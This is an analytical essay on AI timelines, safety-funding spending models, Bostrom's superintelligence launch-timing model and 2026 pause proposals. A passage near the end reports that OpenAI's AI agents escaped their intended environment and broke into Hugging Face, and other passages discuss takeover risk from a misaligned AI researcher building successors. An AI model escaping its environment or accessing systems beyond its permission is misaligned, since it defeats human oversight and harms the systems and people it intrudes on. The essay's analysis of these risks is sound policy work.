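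Changing a single input can reorder the dates. If Taylor had given people with good enough values a 49% chance of holding power in the 2035 case instead of 65%, her product for that date would fall from 0.275 to 0.207, just below the one for 2027. That 16-point change is much smaller than the 45-point gap between her estimate and MacAskill's lower one. His order changes even more easily. Raising the bottom-row figure for 2045 from 40.1% to 42% would move that date from last place to second.

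Taylor and MacAskill concede that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable. They want the exercise to show that the value of the future belongs in the calculation.

The appendix rests on a more basic assumption, that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. A future under people with mediocre values therefore counts for almost nothing. For someone who thinks almost any future under human control would be worth having, there is little difference between the dates, and the hurdle largely disappears. Work against takeover would then have more leverage in the 2027 case whenever it could cut the risk by more there.

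The ratio of 1.3 or 1.6 also does not measure the benefit of delaying AI until 2035. Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress in the later cases partly because a late arrival would mean that AI had proved hard to build, and a deliberate delay would not make AI any harder to build.

### Who should prepare for which date?

| Kind of work | Date with most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work on preventing takeover, by experienced people who can start at once | Nearer 2027 | They can cut the risk by more |
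| Funding for work on preventing takeover | Nearer 2035 | Money takes time to turn into useful work |
| Improving the future without takeover | Later, perhaps 2045 | That future is more likely to exist |

The case for the first row is quite good. Cotton-Barratt's rule and the growth rates above suggest that a researcher-year accomplishes two to six times as much in the 2027 case, above the hurdle of 1.3 to 1.6. The advice suits people who already know the field, since a newcomer could spend most of the remaining year learning it.

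Taylor and MacAskill doubt that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety before the end of 2027, because it takes time to build organisations and train researchers. If progress is slower, there may be a period when AI can do human-level safety research under human control. Funders could then pay for as much of this research as their budgets allowed, without having to find or train researchers.

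Events in 2026 fit this view. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, two large funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, together gave $460 million in 2025 and expect to give $1.35 billion in 2026. Yet Coefficient Giving, the larger of the two, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is still short of capacity. One of its teams is planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates.

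Far more money may follow. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November. Many employees who might also give cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If AI research is automated by the end of that year, their money will have had only months to do any good. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable" and that its value depends on the share price. These facts don't settle how fast donors should spend, since some projects that would produce results in 2035 have to start now.

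The advice about improving the future has the weakest support. Taylor and MacAskill cannot tell whether such improvements are easier to make early or late, so they rely on the higher chance of avoiding takeover if strong AI comes later. That advantage is limited, though. If the chance of avoiding takeover were two in three in the 2027 case, this work would be at most 1.5 times as valuable in the 2045 case, even if avoiding takeover were then certain.

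Neglect could easily outweigh a factor of 1.5. At the growth rates above, the total work done by 2045 would be 5.6 to 56 times the total done by 2027. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* reports seeing almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) if timelines are short. Taylor and MacAskill think better understanding could still make later work much more productive, but without an estimate of how much, the case for 2045 supports little more than a tentative preference.

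Taylor and MacAskill think that recruiting school pupils, backing candidates for junior political office and building up AI safety research in China are valuable mainly if strong AI comes late. They think writing detailed plans that use existing safety techniques is most valuable if strong AI comes soon. Delaney likewise thinks that staff at leading developers and officials in key posts should concentrate on very early dates, while a pupil with the same forecast should plan for later ones.

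For the field as a whole, Delaney tentatively suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks strong AI has a 30% chance of arriving. For the forecaster with the lottery tickets, that date is in 2029, about two years before the median. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, since in principle a planner should weigh every date.

### Does work for an early date go to waste?

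If AI takes longer than expected, some of the effort spent preparing for 2027 may prove unnecessary. The commenter on Ord's essay who wants most people to focus on early arrival thinks the loss would be small, because work aimed at short timelines usually still helps if timelines are long, while work aimed at long timelines tends to help less if AI comes soon. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

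Taylor and MacAskill accept part of this. By working on urgent problems now, people form a research community that can turn to other problems if there is time. Delaney adds that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, because anyone who learns that AI is further away than expected also gains time to make a new plan.

Work that has to happen in sequence is the main exception. A movement that grows by 20% a year for ten years ends up six times as large, and working harder at the end can't make up for a late start. Speaking to the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice that everybody should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. His example was a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if AI is two years away but might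 be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

The commenter's reply is strongest for research, since a method for monitoring AI systems does no harm if it is ready early. It is much weaker for founding a frontier AI company, which may speed up AI development whether or not strong AI comes soon.

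## When should money and labour be spent?

A donor preparing for short AI timelines must still choose how much to spend this year and how much to save. A researcher must similarly choose between working on the problem now and training first. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) set out the main considerations, and later authors put several of them into equations.

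Ord's reason for waiting is that people can better judge what work is needed as the danger gets closer. Someone who starts early might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then find that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

Other considerations favour an early start. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less work if it changes course sooner, and training is useful for all the years that follow it. Early work can also bring in more workers, and Ord thought one extra hour of movement building might well lead to a hundred extra hours of later labour. Finally, some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Ord was least sure about this point, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

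He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early technical research that tests whether a risk is real or gives the field academic credibility.

Ord's advice depended on when people then expected human-level AI. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of mostly building and steering the field, with more of the specific research later. That decade has passed, and anyone who accepts his reasoning and expects strong AI by 2031 should now favour direct work, since the problem is much easier to see and a new movement would have little time to grow.

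### A model of the best spending rate

Ord suggested that quantitative models might add a good deal. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built one for money. They imagine a single funder who controls everything the community has set aside for AI risk and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. With their central guesses filled in, the main equations are:

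- **Money:** d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*
- **Research:** d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*
- **Influence:** d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*
- **Preparedness:** *S* = (γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)
- **Chance of success:** *Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))
- **The funder's goal:** maximise *U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

The funder starts with capital *M*, which grows at rate *r*, and each year spends *x* on research and *y* on influence. Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital would grow by 20% a year at first, because new donors as well as investments had been adding to it, and that growth would then fall to 8.5%.

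Spending builds up a stock of safety research, *R*, and a stock of influence over AI developers, *I*. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns within each year. Ten times as much research spending in one year produces only about twice as much new research, so spreading the money over several years produces more than leaving it all to the end. Research also loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change, and influence halves about every 2.8 years. The factor *c* falls as more groups compete for developers' attention. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

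The stocks of research and influence combine into preparedness, *S*, where γ is the weight on research and ρ measures how easily research can substitute for influence. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve with steepness *l* and midpoint *S*₀. A little more preparedness hardly helps when *S* is very low, helps a great deal in the middle of the curve, and helps much less near the top.

The model weights the chance of success at each date by *p*(*t*), the probability that AGI arrives then. The last factor applies a discount of 2% a year for the risk of other catastrophes that could make the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest *U*, though it does not always find the best one.

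The funder may also get a warning shortly before AGI arrives and quickly spend some of its remaining money, a possibility the main results leave out. When Cook and Corlouer added six months' warning, in which the funder could spend 10% of its money, *U* rose by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Adding a warning also raised the best early spending rate, although a warning might seem like a reason to save.

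These warning results are shaky. The model raises spending to different powers before and after the warning, so the comparison depends on the unit of money. Counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies *x*^0.3 by 63, but the corresponding term during the warning, which has a power of 0.05, by only 2.

### What the model recommends

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. The table gives the approximate best yearly rate for 2022–2030 and, in brackets, the relative gain in *U* over spending 4% a year indefinitely.

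| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.85%) | 5–6.5% (+1.55%) |

A 15% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. Cook and Corlouer's summary gives a gain of 15–50% over a simple projection of actual spending, but six of the nine cases in the table fall below 15%. They describe the table's figures as lower bounds. The gain over a funder who spends only what the capital earns each year is typically 5–15%.

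If the problem is harder, funders should spend faster when AGI is close and more slowly when it is far away. A funder with decades can save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve, but one with eight years does not have time to save that much.

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the Metaculus median was 2040, so the middle column was the conventional view and the 2030 column an aggressive one. By early 2026 the median was about 2033, roughly seven years away, which is close to the eight years in the 2030 column. If nothing else had changed, the conventional forecast would now imply spending about 30% a year on a problem of medium difficulty, instead of 12%. Cook and Corlouer didn't test medians as early as 2027 or 2028, which would presumably push the rate higher still.

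Cook's starting figure of $4 billion came from an estimate of the effective altruism movement's total wealth. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. In the model, halving the starting money cuts *U* by 31%, about twice the gain from better timing in the table's central case. With much less money, it is also better to save for longer.

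The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Cook later let nearly all of them vary at random and looked for spending rates that did well across the results. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results were preliminary and came from few samples, but the rates are far below 35%, which suits only a funder who is confident both that AGI is near and that making it safe is hard. Cook expected the rates to be higher without a warning period, the opposite of the main model's result.

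Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats safety research that the funder doesn't pay for. If outsiders do a great deal of this research, the funder's own spending schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so it can't be used to estimate the value of money spent on slowing development.

They built a second version that is closer to Ord's question about labour. In it, a community divides its effort between building capacity, such as skills and trust, and direct work that soon loses its value. With a 2030 median, the community should use 5–10% of its capacity each year on direct work, compared with up to about 3% for the later medians. The heaviest direct work begins after the most likely year of arrival because they assumed that capacity would grow by 40% a year at first, which makes waiting worthwhile even as the chance of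 being too late rises.

### An earlier model with a 5% ceiling

A year earlier, Michael Dickens (2021) had reached a much lower figure in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* He also found that shorter timelines justify faster spending, but the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. With a median arrival date ten years away, the best rate was 5% for the first decade. With a median around 2050, it peaked at 3%, and with a median a century away, it was zero for the first 50 years.

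In this model, nobody knows how much research is needed to make AGI safe. Once a decade, donors choose how much to spend on research, and they invest the rest. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, their benefit is the logarithm of their remaining money. Otherwise, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

The best spending rate in the 2021 model is low mainly because the model values leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens only minimised the chance of extinction, and the best plan spent a much larger share of the money each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value. Unlike the 2021 model, theirs assumes that influence becomes more expensive, which is a reason to buy it early. Their assumption that the funder's capital grows fast may also contribute to their higher spending rate, since the best rate fell when they assumed slower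 growth.

Dickens gave leftover money a value partly to make the test harder, since the case for speeding up is stronger if it holds even when the money has other good uses. Valuing leftover money makes sense for a donor who also supports other causes. But if AGI could kill everyone, that money is a very small part of what is at stake, and the lower rate is hard to defend.

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers how quickly to donate savings from a technology start-up, assuming that money will stop mattering once AI has transformed the world. If that were certain to happen in five years, Dickens would give away 20% of the starting sum each year, and if in ten years, 10%. For someone who thinks the two dates equally likely, Dickens recommends putting half the money on each plan, so that they give 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for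 five more. With a full probability distribution over dates and a median of seven years, the first year's share is about 20%. This rule spreads gifts evenly and does not calculate which schedule does the most good, so it supports a high rate of giving less strongly than Cook and Corlouer's model does.

### A two-period example

A smaller model makes the importance of leftover money easier to see. Suppose a donor spends a share *s* of a budget now, and the rest doubles before a second and last chance to spend. In each period, the amount of useful research is the square root of spending. With probability *p*, strong AI arrives between the two periods and only the first batch counts. Otherwise both batches count.

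If the donor spends a share *s* of the money now and the chance of early arrival is *p*, the expected amount of useful research is √*s* + (1 − *p*)√(2(1 − *s*)). This is highest when *s* = 1/(1 + 2(1 − *p*)²). If the chance of early arrival is 50%, the donor should spend 1/(1 + 2 × 0.25), or 67%, now.

If money left unspent when strong AI arrives early still does a fraction *k* of the good it would have done in the second period, the best share becomes *s* = 1/(1 + 2(1 − *p* + *kp*)²).

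| Chance of early arrival | Leftover money worthless (*k* = 0) | Worth half as much (*k* = 0.5) | Worth just as much (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 36% | 33% |
| 25% | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% | 47% | 33% |
| 75% | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 98% | 62% | 33% |

Timelines matter a great deal in the first column and not at all in the last. Short timelines therefore justify fast spending only if money can do much less after strong AI arrives.

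Higher investment returns are a reason to wait in this calculation. If unspent money grew tenfold instead of doubling, a donor in the first column with a 50% chance of early arrival should spend only 29% now. In Cook and Corlouer's model, by contrast, higher returns were associated with faster spending.

### How much is a better forecast worth?

Better forecasts are useful to a funder only if they change the budget. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the main model to estimate the benefit, with a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one from Metaculus with a median of 2039. Cook found the best schedule under the old belief and under the new one, then compared how well both would do if the new belief is right.

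Cook reports in the summary that a funder who moves from near-certainty in the medium timeline to near-certainty in the short one, and changes the schedule to match, gains 40% in utility (the discounted chance of success). Moving the other way gains 20%. In the worked example for a problem of medium difficulty, these gains are roughly reversed: 20% for moving to short timelines and 35% for moving to medium ones. Cook probably swapped the two directions in the summary, because the discussion also states that people already convinced of short timelines have the most to gain from checking them.

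If so, wrongly believing that AGI is near is a worse mistake in this model than wrongly believing it is far off, because money spent too early can't grow. But Cook notes that funders in 2022 were spending more slowly than even the medium timeline justified, so evidence for short timelines would probably have been worth more to them than the model implies.

Funders gain very little from adjusting their spending after a small change in their timelines. Cook found almost no gain when a funder's confidence in the short timeline moved by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it moved from 40% to 60%. Similarly, in the two-period example, when leftover money is worthless, a donor whose confidence moves from 40% to 60% gains 1.8% by adjusting the budget, while one whose confidence moves from 10% to 90% gains 39%. Moving a few dollars between periods makes little difference near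 the best plan because the last dollar does about as much good in either period.

By the same arithmetic, if Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% were their chances of early arrival, either would lose less than 3% by following the other's spending plan. A funder therefore has little reason to change its budget whenever a forecast moves by a few months.

### Is the arrival of strong AI really a deadline?

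In 2026 some large donors had to consider when to spend their money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the potential charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Spending 10% of that a year would come to $40 billion, though the $400 billion estimate depends on the two companies' volatile valuations.

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about research in progress, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson doubt that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. They discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. Investments in AI could plausibly have grown 10 to 100 times by then, and AI workers would remove the hiring problems that now stop organisations from expanding quickly. MacAskill worries that the argument fails if good philanthropy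 depends on slow lessons from the real world, which AI labour can't speed up. They also think the case is much weaker for small donors.

Carol N (2026) argues in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a large donor should give 30–50% of their present budget before the end of 2029, and reports that MacAskill's draft suggested about 5%. Spread evenly from August 2026, Carol N's figure is 9–15% a year and MacAskill's is about 1.5%.

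The main objection to waiting is that most of the people likely to give large sums later already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow just as fast. Carol N imagines a donor whose billion dollars would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion, the other money may have grown to a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's share will be about 1%. This objection is strong if donors are competing for the same opportunities, but weaker if an intelligence explosion creates so much useful work that even a trillion dollars would not cover it.

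The expected returns are also in dispute. A commenter on Dickens's 2026 post suggested that specialised AI funds might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens, who usually assumes 5% after inflation, replied that funds with outstanding records tend to return to average performance. Anyone who plans to wait for a hundredfold gain needs some reason to think that the market has mispriced AI companies.

Coefficient Giving has chosen to speed up its grantmaking. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It cites shorter timelines and an expected wave of new donations, which it thinks a larger field will put to better use.

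This is Ord's argument for early growth, with a delay of a few years instead of a few decades. MacAskill accepts a version of it. Carol N quotes him as saying that the best use of money now is often whatever will let a donor give more, and more effectively, in the crucial period. She replies that ordinary grants already do much of this, because new organisations gain experience and donors learn what works.

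## Should development be slowed, and when?

Cook and Corlouer assumed that a funder's money could not delay AGI. Many people now want to delay it. A delay would give safety researchers more time but would also postpone any benefits of the technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these effects with a model that counts only the interests of people now alive. He finds that these people should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe, though a short pause just before launch may be worthwhile.

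### When is a launch worth the risk?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everybody keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, so life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

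(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future: a discount rate of 3% a year would lower the original 97% to 44%.

### How much must a delay achieve?

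Bostrom next lets people delay a launch while safety work reduces the risk, since launching now and never launching aren't the only options. For example, a person with an average chance of dying might consider whether to delay a launch by a year if it would carry a 20% risk today.

- By waiting, the person gains about one more year of ordinary life.
- In the model, the person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so missing an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years. That costs 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years.
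- Each percentage point that safety work takes off the risk is worth 1% of 1,400 years, or 14 years.

To make up for the 27 years lost, the delay therefore has to reduce the risk by more than 27/14, or about 1.9, percentage points.

The general rule follows from the formula in Bostrom's appendix for the expected years of life if the launch happens at time *t*:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*₁

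Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *P* is the risk that a launch at that moment would kill everyone. The first term counts the years people live while they wait, and the second counts the years they can expect afterwards. Differentiating shows that *E* is still rising, so waiting still pays, as long as:

yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

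| Current risk | Yearly fall that justifies waiting | As a share of the current risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 46% |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 10% |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.4 points | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 points | 0.06% |

When launching an AI is more likely to kill everyone, delaying the launch does less harm, because people who die waiting would probably have died in the launch anyway. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, developers should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, they should launch once the risk falls to about 19%.

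Very slow progress is a reason to launch sooner in this model. If researchers remove only 1% of the remaining risk each year, people facing a 50% risk should launch at once, since waiting would gain them too little. (One entry in the table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appears to be wrong. For a 95% risk and 1% progress it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

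Assuming a constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right but has too many people dying early, because half the people alive are in their early thirties or younger. With the actual rate, waiting a year at 20% risk is worthwhile if the risk falls by about half a percentage point, instead of 1.9 points. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so this correction supports a delay of a few years more strongly than a delay of decades.

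### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom doesn't think every year of safety work is equally useful. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can test the real one, and use it to help with the research, until they have solved the easier problems. His later calculations use rates such as these:

| Period | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
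| Before AGI exists | Up to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after AGI exists | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

At these rates, research during the first 1.3 years after AGI exists would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. Before AGI, at 5% a year, researchers would need almost 13 years to achieve the same reduction. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

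In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and today's risk is either 20% or 50%. If developers could have AGI immediately, their best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. If today's risk is 80%, they should instead launch 2.2 years later than the default date. (These results also assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount the future by 3% a year and that they dislike risk somewhat.)

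Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers can run imperfect tests. Developers then do best by basing the launch date on the test results. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, good results allow earlier launches, and the average wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

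The advice to hurry depends on a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, and on someone being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom has reasons to expect the burst, but the 70% and 25% rates are assumptions. He acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and Greenblatt estimated that a leader could use up two to nine months of lead time. A pause of 1.3 years would outlast that lead, so rivals would have to agree to it. They may be unwilling if the leader has just raced to AGI, especially if its haste made them speed up too.

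### Whose interests count?

The most important objection is that Bostrom leaves out people not yet born. If AI kills everyone, no future generations will exist, whereas if people delay AI and die of old age, their descendants can still benefit from it. Bostrom says he leaves this wider perspective for another time, and in 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

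The model's results change a great deal if only humanity's survival matters. The only drawback of waiting is then that something other than AI might destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year. When the risk from AI is 20%, waiting improves humanity's odds if it lowers that risk by more than 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points, a year. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 0.9% instead of 19%.

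The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and it might be higher in a world with dangerous new weapons. But anyone who gives much weight to future generations should reject the hasty launches in Bostrom's tables.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also objects that the model leaves out what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

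Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not endorse the model's ethical view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also wrote that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the risks.

One critic there replied that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom argued that governments mostly serve their present citizens, spending far more on them than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. The critic answered that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily. Another reader cited a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not rate human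 extinction as uniquely bad. People clearly care about the future of humanity, but the discussion did not establish how much they would give up for it.

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom lets *P* stand for either the expected share of people who die or the chance that everyone does. On the first reading, the simple model would approve a launch certain to kill 96% of the population, because the other 4% would live for 1,400 years and raise the average from 40 years to 56. Very few people would call that an improvement, so a gain in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

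### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that his models do not show whether a real pause would work well. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance more suddenly once it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and a government strong enough to enforce one everywhere could become oppressive.

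These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but if it exempts national security, it may push AI work into the armed forces. A worldwide ban with good inspections could avoid that problem, but it would be the most likely to become permanent.

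He also suggests a more limited deal for a close race between the United States and China. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that their biggest data centres were idle. The pause would have a clear end, but both governments would have to agree to let inspectors in.

### What people proposed in 2026

The least demanding proposal is "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter in which AI company employees asked only for the tools to slow development. They did not say what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last (Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

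OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In an early count based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Some signatories wanted the option of an indefinite ban, while another opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

Fortune found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, thought the signatories had played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2–20% or 90%. Mowshowitz partly agreed but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

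The question became more urgent that month, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz had considered a compulsory slowdown premature, but after the incident he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models. The company did pause parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In September, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to slow down together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

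#### Amodei's two essays

Amodei opposes a general pause, but in his November essay he proposes rules for Congress to pass. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

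Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. In Bostrom's terms, he cares more about how fast people can reduce *P* than about its present value. At a risk of 20%, Bostrom's rule would justify the proposed 90-day wait if it lowered the risk by only about half a percentage point, even with the exaggerated death rate in Bostrom's model. But the wait would apply to each much stronger AI model, so the delays could add up.

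Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly, although Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call. Axios reported in December (*AI leaders beg*) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

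Sacks has a point about some of the rules, because risk assessments and outside tests cost a small company about as much as a large one and so favour established firms. Karpf had already objected to an industry that polices itself. A compulsory wait, however, would hold back the company with the strongest model and give its rivals time to catch up, so it would hurt Anthropic most if Anthropic is in the lead.

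#### A pause before AI takes over the research

Lifland and colleagues want a substantial slowdown or, ideally, an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and others, sets out this approach. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) safe, and that people would be in an extremely bad position if one with the wrong aims built its own successors. They also fear that China could steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

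The forecast is central to this proposal, because Lifland and colleagues call a pause or slowdown incredibly urgent if SAR is coming in 2027. It also resolves much of their apparent disagreement with Bostrom, who thinks a pause achieves most at a late stage, since that stage has almost arrived if SAR is only months away. They would still disagree about whether to pause before or after building the most dangerous system. Bostrom would pause after, so that researchers can study the system itself, while Lifland and colleagues would pause before, because they think the companies couldn't build it safely.

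Mowshowitz reports that Christiano reached a similar conclusion on Patel's podcast, calling for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. The pause would have no set length, so someone would have to decide when they had improved enough.

#### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

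Such limits need a measure of ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers can calculate perplexity quickly and without human graders.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work with OpenAI on the problem but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For instance, a company could make a model worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its other skills intact.

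Kaplan also expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies would then keep making their models more capable in ways that perplexity does not measure.

Counting the computation used in training is not an easy substitute for measuring capability. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit set at that level would not have stopped them. Capability limits are still defensible despite these objections, but they probably need several measures, including tests of what a model can do in AI research.

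#### A ban in law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill's definitions are too broad (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*). In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

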